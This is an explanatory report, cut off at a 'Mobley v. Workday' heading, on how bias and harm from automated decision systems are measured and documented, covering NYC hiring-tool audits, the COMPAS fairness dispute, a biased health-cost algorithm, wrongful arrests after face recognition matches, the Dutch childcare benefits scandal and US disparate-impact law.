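Researchers rarely get records like these, and New York City has tried to make employers publish some of the results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit must give a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, but it needn't cover age or disability.

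The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits on employers' and auditors' websites. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A share this high can occur even if low ratios are rare, because a full audit contains about 20 ratios. If each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independent of the others, 56% of audits would include at least one low ratio. Some of the groups are also so small that their ratios could fall below 0.8 by chance, and the law doesn't require a significance test.

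The larger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, it selected 95 of 150, and the ratio is 1.27.

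In general, if a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *k*, and *x* applicants are missing from the count, the group's true selection rate lies between

*k* / (*a* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever an audit disclosed how many people were missing. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Because the missing applicants are very unlikely to have all belonged to one group, they also calculated the limits assuming that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The share then fell to 28%. In the example above, that assumption makes 25 of the missing people women, and the lowest possible ratio is 0.72, which still assumes that the tool rejected all 25. Both percentages cover ratios that could have been below 0.8 given the published data, not ratios known to be below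 it.

A complete audit can also fail to describe how an employer uses the tool. Many hiring tools produce a score, and the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer with 2,000 applicants may look only at the top 5%. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. That group's impact ratio is about 0.85 at the median, which passes, but about 0.66 among the top 5%, which fails.

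The law lets a vendor pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance also seems to call for merging different jobs, which is how the disparities at pymetrics disappeared. Where there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data. Some of the test data that Gerchick and colleagues found consisted of randomly generated applicant scores, which would show no real difference between groups whatever the tool did.

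The published audits probably aren't typical either, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 5% had posted an audit, as Galdón-Clavell reports. In those audits, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

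The state's comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the city agency responsible has since become more aggressive in general and has made algorithmic decisions a priority.

### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

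Even a perfect audit of selection rates cannot show whether the software judged people correctly. A group might be selected less often because the tool underrates its members, or because fewer of them could do the job. Records of what happened afterwards can help distinguish these explanations, but a dispute from 2016 shows that people with the same outcome data can still disagree about whether a system is fair.

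The dispute was about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts used to predict reoffending. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and checked who was back in jail for a new offence within two years.

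| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those who didn't reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, among those who did) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (reoffended, among those flagged) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, used correct figures to reach opposite conclusions about whether the COMPAS score was biased. ProPublica concluded that it was, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, whatever their race.

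Within months, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved a version of the same result. The difficulty comes from the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.

In a hypothetical population, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, as will 200 of the 1,000 in group B. In group A, a score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. The table shows the results if the score has the same error rates in group B as in group A, and if it has the same predictive value instead.

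| | Group A | Group B with the same error rates | Group B with the same predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |

With equal error rates, half of the people flagged in group B are harmless, compared with a fifth in group A. To raise group B's predictive value to 80%, the same as group A's, the score has to flag only 40 harmless people in group B, which lowers that group's false positive rate to 5%. Harmless people in group A are then four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged.

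Chouldechova put this in a formula. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the predictive value and *m* the false negative rate, then

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

Suppose a fraction *p* of a group of *N* people will reoffend, the score misses a fraction *m* of them, and a fraction *v* of the people it flags will reoffend. The score then correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*) people, and for each of them it wrongly flags an average of (1 − *v*) / *v* others. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who won't reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

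We therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters more, and there are serious arguments on both sides. It is an injustice to jail someone for months because of a score when they were never going to reoffend, and in Broward County Black defendants faced a higher risk of this. But to equalise the false positive rates, a court would have to use a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, and so treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) adds that error rates would differ even if a court knew everyone's exact risk and applied one cut-off to all, because a group with more people just above the cut-off will have more false positives. On this view, a gap in error rates is weak evidence of an unfair rule.

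The base rates may also be wrong, because the records show arrests rather than crimes committed. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% is too high relative to the 39%, and some Black defendants counted as correct predictions are no more dangerous than white defendants whom police did not arrest. This error would make the score look fairer than it is, and nobody can detect it from the arrest records alone.

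ProPublica's data also contained a more ordinary error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year data included some people who reoffended and whom ProPublica should have excluded using the same cutoff date it applied to everyone else. This inflated the reoffending rates and affected the predictive values, but not the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

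Courts continued to use such scores. In July 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing if they received a written warning about its limits, including the concern that it might rate minority offenders as higher risk. The dispute largely ended researchers' search for a single measure of fairness. Researchers who report only one measure should explain why they chose it.

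### Outcome tests

An outcome test, an idea proposed by the economist Gary Becker, looks only at the people an organisation accepted, because most organisations never learn how those they rejected would have turned out. If a lender holds women to a higher standard than men, only the safest women will get loans, and they should repay more often than the men who borrow. A higher repayment rate among women is therefore a sign of bias against them.

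The test's weakness is that groups can differ in how their risks are distributed. Suppose we know each applicant's true chance of repaying a loan.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 0 | 30 |
| 80% | 20 | 50 |

If the lender accepts anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, everybody gets a loan. We would expect 92 of the 100 borrowers in group A to repay, and 86 of the 100 in group B. An outcome test would suggest that the lender had been harder on group A, although the lender applied the same standard to both groups.

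Now suppose the lender secretly requires a 90% chance of repayment from group B. It accepts only 50 people, and we would expect 46 of them (92%) to repay. The two groups' repayment rates are now equal, so the outcome test detects no bias, although the lender has turned away 50 people from group B whom it would have accepted had they been in group A.

Statisticians call this infra-marginality. Discrimination changes the minimum standard for acceptance, but the repayment rate is an average over everyone accepted, and most of them may be well above that minimum.

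Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, showed that this happens in practice. They analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina with a method that estimates both the distribution of risk in each group and the level of suspicion at which police decide to search. Searches of Black drivers found contraband only slightly less often than searches of white drivers, which on its own would suggest a small bias. But the new method indicated that police searched Black drivers on much weaker suspicion. The method depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, so its results are better evidence than those of the simple test but not conclusive.

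The problem is easier to solve for software than for police officers, because software usually stores the score it based each decision on. Researchers can compare people from different groups who got the same score and check whether their outcomes were the same. They still have to choose which outcome to compare.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In 2019 that choice exposed a serious bias in American health care. Hospitals and insurers were using software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically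 put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (an average of 4.8 against 3.8), so they had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if the hospital had put forward equally sick patients of both races, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those it selected automatically, instead of 17.7%.

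The algorithm didn't use race, and it worked as designed, predicting how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so an outcome test using cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

But cost was a poor proxy for medical need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, though they cost more in emergency care and dialysis. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors probably both contributed. The algorithm correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less, and hospitals then treated them as if they were healthier.

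To check this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. This experiment makes the case much stronger than most findings from records because it shows that the choice of what to predict could produce a large disparity on its own.

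The researchers could do this because hospital records contain a measure of need that is separate from the one the algorithm used. The pymetrics and Barcelona data contain no such measure. Even illness counts are imperfect, since doctors can record only the conditions they have diagnosed. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap was larger than the one in the study.

Obermeyer and colleagues took the results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had, in total, nearly 49,000 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because they judged the new version by the kind of measure they had trained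 it to predict.

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, asking it to either show that the software didn't discriminate or stop using it. About two weeks later, the financial regulator began investigating the Apple Card.

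## How harm to people is documented and traced to a system

Documenting harm means starting with an injured person and tracing the injury back to the software. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many Black patients the hospital's software had passed over, but they didn't identify one whose illness got worse as a result.

### From an output to an injury

An investigator has to establish five links to show that a system harmed someone, and a sixth to call the harm bias.

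| Link | In a wrongful arrest | Records that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A named man who isn't the man in the footage | Work, phone and bank records that place him elsewhere |
| Injury | Nights in jail, a lost job, debts | Jail logs, payslips, medical and eviction records |
| Output | The software returned his photograph | A search log with the image, the candidates, their scores and the software version |
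| Decision | A detective sought a warrant because of the match | The warrant application, emails, the detective's testimony |
| Counterfactual | Police would not have arrested him without the match | The other evidence police had at the time |
| Group | The false match was more likely because he is Black | That software's error rates for each group |

The injured person can usually prove the first two links. The police or the company, which may be the accused party, holds the records for the next two. No record directly shows the fifth, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Manjang, the Uber Eats courier, could prove he had lost his work, but Uber blamed human error, and the case ended before a tribunal could decide between the two accounts.

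The sixth link almost always depends on evidence from outside the case. Suppose a system produces false matches in 10 of every 1,000 searches for Black people and 2 of every 1,000 for white people. If the lower rate applied to both groups, eight of those ten false matches would not have happened, so there is roughly an 80% chance that the difference in error rates explains any one of them. If one group's rate is *r* times the other's, the chance is (*r* − 1)/*r*, so a ratio of 1.5 gives a chance of only one in three. The calculation requires error rates for the software, settings and image quality that police actually used, and the person suing rarely has them.

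### Three arrests after face matches

In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The state police ran a still from the security footage through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams as the ninth-closest candidate. Detroit police put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the footage, not the theft. She picked him, and police arrested him in January 2020.

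Williams was driving home from work when the theft happened. The technology site techyes reports that he spent 30 hours in detention, that the prosecutor's office apologised, and that police admitted "sloppy investigative work". The first five links are unusually strong in this case. Police had no reason to suspect Williams before the search, and would almost certainly not have arrested him without it.

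Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and paid $300,000, according to the legal information site Humanoid Liability. The policy changes probably matter more to other people. Detroit officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, the combination that led to Williams's arrest. The city also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

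Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, whose omissions are central to the case. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge wrote that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This finding about what would otherwise have happened is provisional, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

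Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. After a hearing in April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended her claim against the detective without a trial in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up, so the detective had more evidence than the facial recognition match. An arrest can be a documented harm even if the officer who made it isn't liable.

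Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes what her lawsuit alleges. A woman used a fake identity card at several banks. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photo through face recognition software, which returned a social media photo of Lipps as a possible match. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she got out on Christmas Eve, after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee.

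The length of her detention is harder to attribute to the match. Lipps spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the state resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter. The match caused only part of the six months if Tennessee would have jailed her for those violations anyway, but it may have caused all six if nobody would have pursued them without the Fargo warrant. This affects how much of her other losses, including her home and car, we can trace to the match.

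According to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), Fargo police at first denied wrongdoing, but their chief admitted in March 2026 that the investigation had contained errors. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps. Her lawyer says the authorities have never formally stated that she was uninvolved, so even the first step, showing that police had the wrong person, rests on her bank records and the dropped charges.

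### Software errors and failures to check

The software may not have made a mistake in Lipps's case. According to her lawsuit, she doesn't look like the woman in the banks' security footage. But the software searched for the face on the card, and a fraudster can put anyone's photograph on a fake card. If the photograph was of Lipps, the software matched it correctly, and the error was assuming that the woman carrying the card was the woman pictured on it.

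In most of the other cases the software did suggest the wrong person, and officers then failed to notice the mistake. Yu and Wessler describe the evidence against these matches in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the man in the picture. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

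Yu and Wessler, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, argue that facial recognition software also undermines the checks meant to catch its mistakes. The software picks out people who look like the suspect. If police then put such a person in a line-up with strangers who look less like the suspect, the witness will naturally choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved such a line-up.

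Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when he is in a line-up of six. When he isn't, and all six people look equally like him, the witness picks the police's suspect about one time in six. A pick then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by 0.8 / 0.167, or 4.8. But if an innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick him 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.3. If the suspect had a 20% chance of being guilty beforehand, a pick would raise it to 55% in the first line-up and 25% in the second.

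Both the software and the officers can be to blame for wrongful arrests. If software produces 20 false matches and officers act on a tenth of them, two innocent people are arrested. Halving either the number of false matches or the share that officers act on would prevent one of those arrests. Defenders of the technology blame the officers, because police policies treat a match as a lead and not as an identification. In Osorio's case, the department's policy reportedly required more than a match, but a policy offers little protection if officers keep breaking it.

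### How many people, and from which groups

The ACLU keeps the most widely cited count of wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. The count was 14 people in April 2026 and 15 in June, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Robert Dillon, the man in the title, was already on the April list. The fifteenth person may be a North Carolina man whose case emerged just before the June announcement. The North Carolina man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

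The count appears to leave out Osorio, since Kentucky isn't among the states the ACLU listed in June. It probably also misses several people in New York City. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition there in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). The ACLU's April list included one arrest from the city. Adding Osorio and the other six would bring the total to about 22.

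Most of the known victims of these wrongful arrests are Black. In August 2024, six out of seven were, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. How strongly this suggests that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces depends on how often police search for Black suspects, and no national record of that exists. The table shows three possibilities, using an invented total of 7,000 searches. The last column gives the chance that six or more of seven victims would be Black if a search were equally likely to lead to a wrongful arrest whatever the suspect's race.

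| Searches for Black suspects | Searches for others | Wrongful arrests per 1,000 searches, Black suspects | Wrongful arrests per 1,000 searches, others | Ratio | Chance if the risk is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 74% |
| 3,500 | 3,500 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 6 | 6% |
| 1,750 | 5,250 | 3.4 | 0.19 | 18 | 0.1% |

Three of the first seven victims were Black people arrested in Detroit. The city's police reported that 68 of the 70 face searches they ran in roughly the first half of 2020 were for Black people. If that share was typical, we would expect all three Detroit victims to be Black about 92% of the time, even if the software were equally accurate for all groups. The Detroit arrests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the software is less accurate for Black people. Laboratory tests that compare false match rates between groups provide much better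 evidence.

But equal error rates alone wouldn't make the result fair. If nearly all searches are for Black suspects, Black residents still bear nearly all the risk of a wrongful arrest. Whether that is unjust depends on why police search for the people they do, which can't be determined from the list of victims either.

The list has also become more racially mixed as it has grown. Dillon is white, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports, and so is Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail over bank frauds committed in Maryland while she was in Oklahoma. The harm in their cases is just as well documented, but without the sixth link, the cases are evidence of dangerous policing and not of racial bias.

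### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Wrongful arrests have come to light one at a time. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on their childcare benefit. The government first estimated about 26,000 victims, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000.

The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare. The authority paid it in advance and checked some claims afterwards. From 2013, a risk classification model helped the authority choose which claims to check. The model learned from earlier claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a risk score. Staff then reviewed the highest-scoring claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and that reviewers got no explanation of why a score was high.

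The worst damage came after the review. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, even if only a few hundred euros were unaccounted for. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused ordinary payment plans to parents it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. People lost their homes and jobs, and marriages broke up.

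It took several inquiries to establish all the links. In 2017 the National Ombudsman documented the harm to 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw, along with two members of parliament, spent years obtaining internal documents. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

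The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which could demand records and question officials, proved in a July 2020 report that the tax authority's model had used citizenship as a risk factor. The tax authority had also kept data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people, which it didn't need for deciding claims. Staff had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In one case, a suspicion about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to pull the records of all Ghanaian applicants, roughly 6,000 people. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

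In November 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath to reconstruct the decisions. A 2017 memo also came to light in which one of the tax authority's legal advisers had concluded that the authority had wronged the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. The committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

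The algorithm was only partly responsible for the harm in the scandal, though people often cite it as the cause. A fraud team, not the model, singled out the Eindhoven families, whose cases are the best documented. For other families, the model affected who faced a review, but the repayment rule turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. Without the model, staff would have chosen claims in some other way, and the rule would instead have ruined some of the families they chose. The inquiries proved that the model used nationality and that the authority injured a great many people, but they didn't establish how many of those people would have escaped if the model had ignored nationality.

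The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reported in 2022 that the Dutch tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than parents of Dutch origin. The institute considered this enough to presume discrimination in individual complaints unless the authority could show otherwise. That is a sensible approach, since the parents had no means of proving why a model had selected them.

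Other parts of the damage are still in dispute. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,100 children whom the authorities had taken into care from affected families between 2015 and 2020. In 2022 it compared these families with similar ones outside the scandal and found no sign that being a victim had made such measures more likely. This is a serious attempt to estimate what would have happened without the scandal, and it is a reason for caution about attributing all those removals to the tax authority. But debt may still have been decisive in individual cases that don't show up in an average. The comparison would also understate the harm if the researchers matched families on circumstances that the debts had already made worse, such as low income.

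### Why harms go unrecorded

Many people never find out that software played a part in what happened to them. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database, police in Miami ran about 2,500 facial recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. The investigation also found that fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that police had used the technology, so the rest could not question the match.

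Sometimes the judge doesn't know that police used face recognition either. In a brief in a Cleveland murder case, the ACLU of Ohio argues that police improperly hid their reliance on it when they applied for a search warrant. In Kimberlee Williams's case, even the detectives knew little about the search. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a national email list, and someone on it ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Without knowing which software was used, the detectives couldn't check its error rates.

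A job rejection leaves even less evidence than a wrongful arrest. An arrest creates a jail record and usually involves a defence lawyer, while a rejected applicant gets a form email at most. Applicants whom the pymetrics models rejected for four different positions would have had no way to tell that all four results came from one vendor's games.

Evidence of a harm can become hard to find even after the harm is proven. Many companies settle claims on condition that the terms stay secret, so later victims can't learn from earlier cases. Clearing an innocent person's record can also remove evidence. The authorities have erased the record of Dillon's arrest, which is obviously right for him, but a researcher who later counted wrongful arrests from police files would miss his case.

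The 15 wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list are good evidence that police make this mistake repeatedly, but they don't allow a reliable estimate of how often. The list seems to contain one in seven of the wrongful arrests in New York City, and the same share nationally would imply a total of about 105. But that share is based on only seven cases. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 58%, which puts the total between 26 and several thousand. New York may not be typical either, because few places have a public defender that tracks these cases.

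### Making harm easier to trace

The simplest remedy is a notice. An organisation that uses software to help reject, accuse or investigate someone can tell that person, name the system and explain how to challenge the result. Police may need to delay a notice to avoid warning a suspect, but that reason no longer applies after an arrest. A notice is only a first step, though. Manjang knew that face checks were involved and still couldn't establish what had gone wrong.

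He would have needed a log. For a face search, a useful one would record:

- the image that police searched with, and who asked for the search
- the software version and threshold
- every candidate returned, with its score
- the candidate whom the officer pursued, and the reason
- the checks that followed and the final outcome, including cases that police dropped

A transparency law doesn't guarantee that police keep adequate records of their use of face recognition. New York City's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that the city's police largely complied with a law requiring them to publish surveillance policies. But it found gaps in their record keeping, training and oversight of face recognition, as The Chief reports. Organisations also need to keep logs long enough for victims to discover the harm. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in 2021 became widely known only in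 2026.

People with access to data can look for victims who haven't come forward. Detroit's review of its warrants since 2017 does this by starting from cases in which police used face recognition rather than from complaints. The review could also provide the missing denominator for calculating how often searches lead to harm if the city published the number of searches and the race of the people involved.

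Recording race or nationality is dangerous. The Dutch tax authority broke the law partly by holding such data and using it against people. But without information about origin, the Institute for Human Rights could not have shown which groups the checks affected most. A reasonable compromise is for a separate body, such as a statistics office, to hold the group data and link it to the decisions, so that the staff and software making the decisions have no access to it.

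Disclosure in court helps people who already face a charge. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant information about the face search that had led to him, including the software's error rates. Prosecutors and vendors object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and slows cases. A judge can limit who sees the confidential parts, and the delay is small compared with jailing the wrong person for six months.

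Some reforms would change how police act on face matches as well as what they record. The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists demands to three Maryland police departments, including a ban on relying on face searches by outside organisations. That would prevent another search by an unknown person with unknown software. The demands also include a ban on arrests based only on a face match and a human identification. Indiana has enacted a protection similar to Detroit's, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

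Secret settlements are harder to fix because the company is often paying for secrecy, and a victim who needs the money may be glad to sell it. A rule could let both sides keep the sum and the names confidential but require the company to report the system, the error and the injury to a regulator. The victim would lose little, and there would already be a record when the next person made the same complaint.

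## What law and regulators accept as sufficient

Most legal systems require more evidence as the consequences get more serious. New York's financial regulator, for example, opened its Apple Card investigation two days after a tweet. To penalise Goldman Sachs, it would have needed proof that the bank had broken the law, and it found none.

In the United States, a rejected job applicant can start an inquiry by filing a sworn charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The applicant needs no statistics to file. If the applicant later sues, the complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the judge assumes those facts are true, as in Osorio's case in Kentucky. To win, the applicant must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

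To get a court order before trial that stops an employer from using hiring software, an applicant must show that they will probably win and that waiting would probably cause harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to the employer and the public interest. Courts usually find that money can make up for lost wages, so these orders are hard to get in hiring cases.

### A disparate-impact claim step by step

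The Supreme Court first held a US employer liable for unintended disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that employees without them were already doing well. Congress wrote the procedure for proving such claims into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

The plaintiff must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The imaginary screener flagged 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 2.9 standard errors. The Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious, so these figures would probably be enough. Because half of each group could do the job, the employer could not defeat this evidence with the common reply that the comparison should include only qualified applicants.

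Hiring software may filter, score and then rank applicants, and an outsider can rarely tell which stage produced a gap in selection rates between groups. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act lets a plaintiff challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In this example, 65 of the 80 people the screener flagged (81%) could do the job, compared with 50% of all applicants, so the employer has a good defence. A real employer would need something like a study comparing scores with later job performance. Showing that the software picks people who resemble current staff would not be enough unless that resemblance predicts good work.

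Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less impact on the group and that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose a version of the screener without the penalty for career breaks flags 43 men and 37 women, and 66 of those 80 people can do the job. This version is slightly more accurate than the original and raises the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.86. Alternatives like this are easier to find for software than for human interviewers, because an expert can run many versions on the same applications, though it is hard to get access to the software and the applications.

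Proving that the practice is unlawful doesn't show which women it hurt. At the men's rate, the screener would have flagged 20 more women. It passed over 70, so the chance that any one of them lost an interview because of the disparity is 20 in 70, or about 29%. On these figures, no individual woman could show that she was probably one of the 20. Courts can deal with this by making the employer prove that it would have rejected a particular woman anyway, or by dividing back pay among the group.

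The rules differ for age and disability. In an age case, an employer can defend a disparity by proving it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers hiring criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability, so a plaintiff may not need group statistics.

### Proof of intentional discrimination

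To prove intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, an applicant must show that the employer rejected them because of their group. Direct evidence of this is rare. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), applicants can instead begin by showing that they belonged to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking for candidates. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the applicant must prove that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

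A large disparity can support a claim of intentional discrimination but seldom proves it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a rule will hurt women is different from choosing the rule because it will hurt them. An employer that keeps using a screener after seeing a bad impact ratio may therefore lack the intent the law requires. A paired test is better evidence because it shows that the signal of a person's group itself changed decisions. With a language model, though, the plaintiff still has to connect the model's behaviour to something people at the company intended.

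Sometimes the connection between the software and the discrimination is obvious. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had applied twice, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview only as the younger person. This single pair of applications was a very good lead because the alleged rule was a simple age cutoff. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing.

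Under the Civil Rights Act, a plaintiff who proves intentional discrimination can get damages for distress and punitive damages, together capped at $300,000 per person for the largest employers. A plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not these damages.

### Mobley v. Workday

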